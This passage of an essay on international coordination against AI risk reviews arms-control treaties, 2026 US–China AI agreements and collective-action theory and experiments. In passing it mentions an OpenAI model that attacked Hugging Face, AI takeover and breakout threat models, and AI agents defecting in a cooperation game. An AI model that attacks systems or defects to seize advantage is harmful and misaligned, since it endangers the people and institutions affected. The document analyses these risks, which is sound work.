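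Inspectors have missed important violations. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while they visited its declared sites, and outsiders learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspections, which each government can accept or refuse. AI inspectors who check only what a government declares may also miss the project that matters.

Responses to violations have depended on how much the great powers cared and what they were willing to risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it disarm. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran, which denied wanting a weapon, in breach of its inspection obligations. Within ten days, both Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

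Rivals can share an interest in keeping a weapon from other countries. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an agreement between Trump and Xi that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The two countries might find it similarly easy to agree that nobody else should build superintelligence. That would not settle what they may build themselves, and countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament.

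### Counting warheads

The START treaties are the best precedent for hostile powers admitting each other's inspectors. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each to 6,000 long-range warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries also exchanged data on their missiles and bombers.

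Small violations mattered little. A government that secretly deployed 50 extra warheads would have exceeded the warhead limit by only about 3 per cent, so even imperfect inspections could reassure both sides. Aschenbrenner doubts that small violations of an AI treaty would matter as little.

New START also shows how an agreement can weaken before it ends. Russia and the United States stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020, nine years into the treaty, because of Covid-19, and never resumed. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to stay within the treaty's limits, and the United States then stopped sharing data too. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026, after fifteen years, with nothing to replace it.

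Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine were unrelated to whether either side was cheating on warheads. A treaty on AI would face the same danger from disputes over Taiwan or trade. It might also lose support if a third country caught up. China never joined the START treaties, and as its arsenal grew, American officials had more reason to question limits that applied only to the United States and Russia.

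### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, three years after President Nixon unilaterally ended the American programme. His advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that weaker countries might copy them. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no routine inspections. A member can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

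The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, served as one of its three depositaries, and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many in an organisation that appeared to be making civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

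The programme had by then continued for most of two decades under the treaty. Western governments had suspected it since Sverdlovsk but could not prove it, and the Soviet Union faced no formal penalty. Supporters of AI limits who expect to rely on whistleblowers can point out that Pasechnik exposed what satellites could not, but he did so about 15 years late, a delay that would be far too long for responding to AI.

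Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Governments have still not agreed on a system. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists already give governments a legal basis for requiring companies to screen DNA orders. According to the paper, states would only have to clarify that these rules cover screening, but even that is likely to be difficult in the present political climate.

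The convention probably did some good by making biological weapons disreputable. No government today admits to having them. This fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding that treaties work mainly by changing norms, though a norm gives little protection against a government willing to lie.

### An agreement that grew stricter

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members tightened the rules repeatedly, and every country eventually joined. *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

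Several things made it unusually easy to agree to cut CFCs. A few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. American officials estimated at the time that the United States would gain more than 60 times what it spent on cutting CFCs, even if no other country did the same. Nobody can claim a similar gain for a country that gives up advanced AI alone.

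The protocol also gave other countries reasons to join. Members stopped trading in the chemicals with non-members, which Barrett considers an important reason the protocol held. Developing countries had an extra ten years to comply, and a fund paid them billions of dollars towards the cost. Access to AI chips could be a similar incentive, since the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would deny them to countries that stayed out.

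Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and measurements from South Korea and Japan soon showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on producers, and emissions fell again within a few years. Governments had time to correct the problem because the ozone layer changes slowly enough that a few years of extra emissions did not ruin it.

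Two features of the Montreal Protocol could be useful for coordinating against existential risk. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, which shows that governments can act on a forecast when the cost is tolerable. The protocol also lets its members speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, so they don't have to negotiate a new treaty each time the science changes, and one government cannot block a stricter rule.

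### Sharing vaccines in the next pandemic

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after three years of negotiation. Under its central bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and drug companies share what they make from them. Participating companies would aim to give the World Health Organization access to 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic, with at least half of that donated.

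Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts an annex with the details of this exchange. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and it was not in force by December 2026. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, left the WHO in January 2026.

This agreement would help with a pandemic of any origin, including an engineered one, but it does little to stop somebody from making a pathogen. It has no inspectors, and it explicitly rules out any WHO power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Its main weakness is that countries find it easy to promise before a pandemic that they will share vaccines, but would have to keep that promise when their own citizens were demanding every dose. Many governments restricted exports during Covid-19, and the agreement has no penalty to deter them from doing so again.

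### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Diplomacy on AI has not yet limited what anyone may build. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same, though the American text schedules the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese text "in" November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but that the Chinese text still calls it AI.

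Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead, American officials could not have known from these texts whether to report it, or how soon. According to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News), economic officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats before the summit, so they may settle such questions later.

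The two countries also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry expected them to sign a memorandum on this. These communications could matter as much as the AI channel if an automated system caused a military accident.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November is harder to assess, because its most important results rest on what American officials said afterwards.

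| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written text, September | Written text, September |
| Incident channel | Written text, September | Written text, September |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks, November | Not in the official account of the meeting |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's remarks, November | Not in the official account of the meeting |

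The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication and coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed on.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave differing descriptions of the military understanding in a single interview. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The idea has a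 partial precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the May 2026 summit and concluded that they meant different things by "stability." Vague language can help leaders start talking, but inspectors cannot check a promise that the parties understand differently.

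The nearest precedent for the incident channel is the hotline for written messages that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere a few weeks later, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If limits on AI also took nine years, they would arrive in 2035. In Plan A's story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal.

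American officials do not present the channel as a first step towards limits. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". ABC News quotes a more hopeful Chinese analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the September agreements as an effort to make stability more durable by building working-level contacts. Both could be right, because an emergency channel can be useful to governments that do not intend to slow down.

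### Chip controls in the same month

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rules also restrict Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own chips. Bessent called the H200 second-tier and thought the Chinese companies were many years behind.

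These controls and the agreements discussed here use the same checkpoint for different purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries get technology in return for restraint. The United States is withholding chips to keep its lead, and it has not offered to supply them if China accepts limits on AI. It could offer to loosen the controls in negotiations, since Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But Bessent told his interviewer that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

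The controls could also weaken a later agreement. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If China built its own supply chain, threatening to cut it off would be much less effective, and inspectors could no longer trace most of the world's chips through the records of a few American and Taiwanese companies. But if Bessent is right about how far behind China is, this would take years, and meanwhile the controls would slow Chinese developers. In the short run, the controls have made relations more difficult. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to a fragile détente.

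### The UN and rival coalitions

The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on AI's risks and benefits but cannot set rules, and neither body deals with military uses. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

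A panel like this could still give governments a common account of the danger, which is one of the conditions for an agreement. Shared scientific assessments did this for the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol's members used them to decide when to tighten the rules. The AI panel would be most useful if American and Chinese officials both trusted its findings, which the American vote makes less likely.

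In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to poorer countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. Spreading AI more widely may give poorer countries a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't by itself restrain the leading developers.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments take a more gradual route. They would begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests the second step will be the hard one. The convention is more than fifty years old and almost every country has accepted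 its ban, but it still has no inspections.

### Which agreements AI limits would resemble

A US–China limit on AI training would be most like New START, in that two rivals hold most of the relevant hardware and inspectors could count it. Controls on who may buy chips would be more like nuclear non-proliferation rules, which restrict uranium enrichment and other sensitive technology. A ban on dangerous AI research would be most like the Biological Weapons Convention, because a small group could break it in an ordinary-looking building.

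The stakes of an agreement on superintelligence are closer to those of the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States offered to give up what might have been a decisive advantage, and misjudging the other side could have been disastrous for either country. The plan failed, whereas the treaties that succeeded mostly left the great powers' security intact. This is evidence against expecting an early agreement on superintelligence, but it is only one case. The United States also already had the bomb in 1946, and giving up that monopoly may have been harder than forgoing superintelligence, which nobody has yet.

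If AI stays under control, the remaining task will be to keep many risks low for a very long time. Montreal is a better model for this than START because its members can tighten the rules as they learn more and it has no expiry date. The Pandemic Agreement may become useful in the same way if it comes into force. But under either agreement, cheating by one member gives the others little reason to fear an attack. Agreements on first strikes or new weapons would need some of Montreal's flexibility and inspections at least as good as New START's, and no existing treaty has both.

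Another difficulty is making such agreements last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention have no end date, but a member can leave either at three months' notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the older of the two, has been in force for 56 years, which is too short to show whether such an agreement can last for centuries.

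## What keeps collective action going

No higher authority can force states to keep their agreements, so an agreement lasts only while its members prefer keeping it to breaking it. Mancur Olson, Robert Axelrod, Elinor Ostrom and Scott Barrett each explained part of how groups keep their members cooperating, and each added a condition that a lasting agreement on AI or weapons would have to meet.

### Olson on small groups and private rewards

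The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the common good to provide it alone, and everyone notices who fails to contribute. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit is too small to justify contributing, and one missing contribution makes no visible difference. Large groups therefore need selective incentives, meaning rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. For example, besides bargaining for wages that non-members also receive, trade unions have offered their members insurance and legal help.

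In the earlier example of five states paying for a measure against engineered pandemics, a state saved 6 by letting the others pay. A benefit worth more than 6 that went only to paying members would remove this incentive. The best benefits for this purpose are ones that members can withhold without losing much themselves, such as access to AI chips.

A drawback of small groups is that the largest member tends to contribute more than its share. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found this in NATO in the 1960s, when the bigger allies generally spent a larger part of their national income on defence. Limits on AI would probably follow the same pattern, since the United States and China would give up the most.

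In *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?*, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (2024) expects climate treaties to fail because he doubts that states will ever enforce a costly agreement. He thinks the only feasible solution is a source of clean energy so cheap that its owner would not mind everyone else using it for free. The equivalent for AI would be a method that made safe systems cheaper to build than dangerous ones. Developers would then adopt it without a treaty, but it would not stop people from misusing systems that obeyed them.

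### Axelrod on repeated dealings

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The winner, "tit for tat", cooperated in the first round and then copied whatever the other program had done in the previous round. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries. Axelrod concluded in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) that rivals can cooperate without trusting or liking each other, provided they expect to meet again and care enough about the future.

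How much they have to care depends on the payoffs. Suppose two governments face a prisoner's dilemma every year. A government gets *C* when both hold back, *T* when it defects alone and *R* when both defect. It counts next year's payoff at a fraction *w* of this year's, either because it is impatient or because the relationship may end. If one defection leads the other side to defect for ever, the government's two choices are worth:

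- Always holding back: *C* + *wC* + *w*²*C* + … = *C*/(1 − *w*)
- Defecting now: *T* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *T* + *wR*/(1 − *w*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that holding back is at least as good when *C* ≥ (1 − *w*)*T* + *wR*, or:

*w* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*)

The ambitious government in the earlier example had payoffs of *T* = 3.5, *C* = 3 and *R* = 1.8. If it faced these payoffs every year, it would hold back as long as *w* was at least 0.5/1.7, or about 0.29. A government that would certainly race in a single game can cooperate in a repeated one, even if it values next year's payoff at slightly less than a third of this year's.

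Retaliation can deter cheating without lasting forever. If the other side defects for one year and then returns to cooperation, the cheater gains 0.5 now and loses 1.2 next year. That loss is enough to deter cheating if *w* is at least 0.42.

Slow detection weakens the deterrent. If a violation stays hidden for *k* years, the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.29. A leader who cares only about his own time in office and has a 25 per cent chance of losing power each year (*w* = 0.75) will cheat unless rivals can find out and respond within four years. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme went unproven for much longer.

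The whole argument fails if one defection ends the game. A government that gained a decisive strategic advantage would not fall back to 1.8 the following year, because nobody could retaliate. It would go on receiving 3.5 every year, which is better than 3 however much it values the future. If *q* is the chance that a breakout proves decisive, the condition for restraint becomes:

*w* ≥ 0.29/(1 − *q*)

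If a breakout has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding (*q*), a government's patience (*w*) has to be at least 0.59. If *q* is above about 71 per cent, no amount of patience is enough, so the government must see at least a 29 per cent chance that a breakout would fail. Gan's requirement that inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time comes from the same formula, (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), with different payoffs.

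A defection that caused extinction would also leave no later round in which to punish it, so repetition adds no deterrent in this case. Only the danger itself could deter a government, and the ambitious government's payoff of 3.5 already allows for a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe.

A known end date causes a milder version of the problem. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so each side expects the other to cheat then and has less reason to comply the year before. Renewable agreements avoid this if members expect to renew them.

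### Ostrom on rules that users enforce themselves

Olson and Axelrod explain why people might cooperate, but say less about the institutions that help them do it. Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed for generations with others that had collapsed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to share:

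1. Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most of the people who must follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
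7. Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each with its own responsibilities.

One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss village where people have shared alpine pastures since the Middle Ages. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the mountain than he could feed through the winter. The villagers could manage without knowing how many cows the pasture could support, as long as the limit was roughly right and anyone could check it by counting. A ceiling on training compute has a similar advantage, because inspectors can count chips even though nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous.

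Mild first penalties are useful because monitors make mistakes. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly accusing a member. If the first accusation ended cooperation for good, the agreement would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If the accusation instead led to a second inspection and a temporary loss of privileges, the members could correct the mistake.

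Cooperation is harder to sustain among states than among villagers, who meet every day and whose pasture can recover from one bad summer. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that lessons from local resources might not carry over to global ones, because global resources involve far more people and change faster, and because there is only one planet to experiment on.

### Barrett on treaties that enforce themselves

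In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argued that a treaty between states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by staying out, and members would carry out the threats that hold it together.

Collective action is difficult even when it would benefit everyone. Suppose each of ten states can pay 30 for a measure that gives all ten a benefit of 12 each. A state that acts alone loses 18, but if all ten act, each gains 90. Treaty members act only if it is worthwhile for them as a group.

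Three members are enough to sustain the treaty, because each contributes 30 and receives 36. If one left, the other two would stop contributing because they would receive only 24 each, and the one that left would lose its gain of 6. A fourth member would gain 18 by staying but 36 by leaving, because the other three would carry on and it would still benefit without contributing. The treaty therefore stops growing at three members, although each of them would gain fifteen times as much under full membership.

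Trade measures can change this. Suppose that each state also gains 5 from trade with each other state, and that members trade only with members. Before counting trade, joining still leaves a state worse off by 18, even after including its own benefit of 12. If the treaty has six members, a seventh would gain six trading partners and lose three, for a net trade gain of 15, which is too little to make joining worthwhile. If it has seven members, an eighth would gain seven partners and lose two, for a net trade gain of 25, which is enough. Once seven states have joined, the other three therefore benefit from joining too, and once all ten are members, none would benefit from leaving.

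The Montreal Protocol worked in much this way. Its restrictions on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals made staying out more costly as more countries joined. It also took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so early members did not have to bear the cost alone. Barrett considered the threat to restrict trade credible because if members had kept trading with countries outside the treaty, factories could have moved there and undone the members' efforts.

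The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would use access to AI chips for the same purpose, but the United States and China would also need their own reason to accept the limits. A known catastrophic threshold could give them one because, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to stay clear of it. But no country can avert the disaster alone, so there is also a worse equilibrium in which every country expects failure and none tries. Countries that know the threshold must still persuade one another that they will all do their part.

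### Avoiding a shared loss in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people cooperate when the theory predicts they should. The best-known game comes from Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it did not, they all risked losing that money.

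| Chance of loss after missing the target | Average left after paying a fair share of €20 | Average left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Players knew the target and the risk, and could see what everyone had contributed. They responded to the danger, but half the groups failed even when success would have left each member five times better off on average.

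Later versions have produced very different success rates. For *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran the game online with 460 people in groups of four. Each player's fair share was still half of the starting money, and the risk was 50 per cent. When people played for themselves and could give any whole amount from 0 to 4 in a round, 91 per cent of groups succeeded, compared with 10 per cent in the original experiment at the same risk. Significantly fewer groups succeeded when people had the same choices but programmed a software agent to play for them.

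AI systems also do well at this game, but not always because of the risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five AI models play Milinski's version. Four of the five gave about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also gave money when there was no risk and giving could only cost them. The models' success when playing with copies of themselves therefore did not show that they were responding to the risk. In mixed groups, one agent that stopped giving in the last round could make an otherwise successful group fail.

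Communication usually helps groups cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations. The genuine free riders did not change, but the cooperative players became more willing to make up for them. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with three rich and three poor players in each group. Non-binding pledges greatly improved the results, because the rich could signal that they would contribute more and the poor were willing to believe them.

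### When nobody knows where the danger begins

AI developers do not know at what capability a takeover becomes possible, so experiments with uncertain thresholds are especially relevant. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be with uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. Uncertainty about severity made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse.

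*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) then tested how much uncertainty about a tipping point people could tolerate. In the experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group, but everyone lost €15 if the group bought too few. The students announced non-binding pledges before they chose how many to buy.

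A simple calculation predicts when they should cooperate. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W* to the buyer. The chip is worth buying only if 15/*W* is at least 0.95, so *W* can be at most about 15.8.

| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
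|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30 per cent chance of safety. With wider ranges, only one of thirty groups had any chance, at 7 per cent. Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, and so did honesty about pledges. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those published in 2012 and apparently come from the same groups, so the two papers do not independently confirm the finding.

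The calculation is less discouraging for existential risk than the results suggest. With a range of 100 chips, buying more would have been worthwhile if the catastrophe had cost each player €95 instead of €15. Extinction is an enormous loss, so fearing it could in principle support restraint even when nobody is sure where the danger begins. But the sacrifice that restraint requires also grows with the stakes. An ambitious government would lose far more by giving up superintelligence than the players did by buying chips.

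Better warnings may help if they are precise. Hurlstone, White and Newell gave 240 people $40 each and had them play Milinski's game in groups of six. Players in a group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of what they had left. When the threshold was known to be $120, 90 per cent of groups gave that much. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent did. Other groups started with the same wide range but learned halfway through that it had narrowed. A range of $84–156 raised the figure to only 40 per cent, while $108–132 raised it to 70 per cent. With ten groups in each version, even the larger improvement could have been due to chance.

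Groups that received the precise warning also mostly stopped near the middle of the range. Only two of the ten reached $132, which guaranteed complete safety and required about $2 more per player than the known threshold. If governments behaved like this, they would slow down in response to better tests for dangerous AI but leave little margin for error.

Slight uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding disaster can make people give more. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, had 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines play in groups of four for 20 rounds. In any round, a random check might wipe out the earnings of a group that had given too little. Players gave 27 per cent more than in a game without disasters. They gave more when the threshold varied between 50 and 70 than when it was fixed at 60, because they aimed for the top of the range. The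 game's theory predicted this, so it does not contradict the earlier collapse under much wider uncertainty.

Two details of this experiment are worrying. Groups that narrowly missed the threshold gave less in the following round, apparently because they thought another check was unlikely so soon. The groups also failed 42 per cent of the checks, which would be far too many if a single failure could be fatal.

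### Protecting people who come later

In those games, the people who contribute to safety also benefit from it. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied a game in which the benefit goes to people who come later. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

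When people chose individually, 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 or less, but one or two greedy players could still empty the pool. Of the 18 pools that reached a second group, only four were still full, and none was full by the fourth group.

In another version, everyone voted on how much to take and received the middle amount. All 20 pools survived in every generation. If fair players vote for 10 and greedy ones for 20, the middle vote is 10 whenever most of the group is fair. When 68 per cent of people are fair, a group of five has about a 15 per cent chance of containing no greedy players, but an 81 per cent chance of having a fair majority. Voting also reassured people that others would not exploit them, and the share who chose a fair amount rose to 88 per cent, which raises the chance of a fair majority to about 99 per cent.

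The vote had to bind all five players, because when it bound only three, the other two could still empty the pool. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools were still sustained after 15 generations under full voting, compared with 1.5 per cent under partial voting. International agreements usually resemble partial voting, since a government can refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol is closer to full voting, because a two-thirds majority can speed up cuts for all members.

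The finding has held up better than many in social science. FORRT's replication record, *Cooperating with the future*, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, a successful one from 2018. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found that people left more for the next group if they had a 50 per cent chance of belonging to it. The effect disappeared when players heard recordings of people chatting, possibly because this made the group seem larger and their own chance of benefiting smaller. Governments rarely have such a stake in the distant future, though young citizens and long-lived institutions may.

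### How far the games apply to states

The success rates are almost useless for predicting how often governments would cooperate. With the same risk, 10 per cent of groups succeeded in one experiment and 91 per cent in another. Most versions also had only about ten groups, and if five of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

The direction of the effects is more informative because it follows from incentives that states also face. People cooperated more when the danger was greater and the threshold clearer, and less when a few people could ignore the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted the sharp change before running their experiment, which is good evidence that the theory describes something real.

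The games leave out much of what makes coordination on AI difficult. Players could see every contribution, while a government may hide a data centre. Players accepted the experimenter's figure for the risk, whereas governments disagree about whether the danger exists. Above all, a free rider in these games saves a few euros and cannot win power over the rest of the group. The games are therefore a better model of pandemics and climate change than of a race to superintelligence.

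States have some advantages over the players in such experiments. Governments have months to negotiate and staff to work out the consequences, and they can punish one another in ways the players could not. Two governments matter most in AI, so cooperation would depend mainly on two parties rather than ten. Larger stakes might also make leaders more careful, although no experiment can test how people behave when extinction is possible.

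### Conditions for lasting cooperation

Together, the theories and experiments suggest seven conditions for sustaining collective action. The table lists them, with an assessment of how well each holds while companies and governments are developing advanced AI, and whether it could hold for generations if no takeover occurs.

| Condition | During AI development | For generations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
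| Shared belief in the danger | Weak. Both leading governments acknowledge some risk, but neither has shown that it fears AI more than it fears losing | Possible, but a long period of safety may make people complacent |
| A clear limit | Available for compute, though not for capability or research | Possible for known weapons, while each new technology would need its own limit |
| Few pivotal parties | Holds for now, because the chips are expensive and come from few factories | Unlikely unless dangerous technology stays costly, and already untrue of biology |
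| Visible compliance | Good for large data centres, poor for research | Depends on inspections continuing and keeping up with new methods |
| Proportionate responses | Difficult, because a breakout might be decisive | Possible if no single violation would be fatal |
| Benefits for members | Available, through chips and access to AI | Possible only while members control something that outsiders want and cannot make |
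| Means of revision | Easy to write into a treaty, but slow if either leading power can block changes | Possible, as the Montreal Protocol has shown for over three decades |

Shared belief depends partly on how governments get their information. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) modelled groups whose members could pay to learn the true threshold. Cheap information helped groups avoid disaster, but expensive information made them fail more often. Nobody in the model would pay more for information than the cost of contributing. When buyers shared what they learned, groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk.

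False information did the most harm when it came from well-connected sources, and large campaigns nearly destroyed cooperation. Cooperation recovered once those sources were gone. Although these results come from a model rather than an experiment, they support jointly funding research on AI risk and publishing the findings. They also suggest that an influential government or company could do great damage by misrepresenting the danger.

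A treaty can set a clear limit even if science cannot identify one. The draft agreement would ban new models whose training reaches a set number of operations, but that number doesn't mark where catastrophe begins, just as Törbel's rule did not measure how much grass the mountain could grow. Crossing an arbitrary limit brings no natural penalty, so members have to punish violations themselves, and the limit is only as strong as their willingness to do so. Barrett and Dannenberg draw the same conclusion about climate change, and recommend measures like Montreal's trade restrictions where the true threshold is very uncertain.

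Proportionate responses are the hardest condition to meet while a breakout could be decisive. A warning or a temporary loss of chips might be too weak to stop a government that expected to dominate the world, while a military attack could start a war. Controls that gave members more time to respond would let them start with mild measures and still have time for stronger ones.

Each of these conditions will probably fail at some point over many generations. Suppose cooperation has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in each generation. If any breakdown were fatal, humanity would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. If people could repair nine breakdowns out of ten, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Disease defences that work without a treaty, or nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, would give governments time to repair cooperation. They would also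 make it more likely that a cheat had to face the others again, which Axelrod's argument requires.

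## Whether AI would make cooperation easier

Some researchers hope AI will remove obstacles to agreement between states. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people worried about existential risk should speed up the most helpful uses of AI, including tools for negotiating and checking treaties.

Talks among many countries are difficult partly because so many deals are possible. Ten states can form 1,013 different coalitions of two or more members, and twenty can form over a million. Diplomats can consider only a few of these, while AI could search far more and estimate what each coalition would accept. It could also help small delegations with their reading. Delegates at climate talks can face more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate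 negotiations* (2025).

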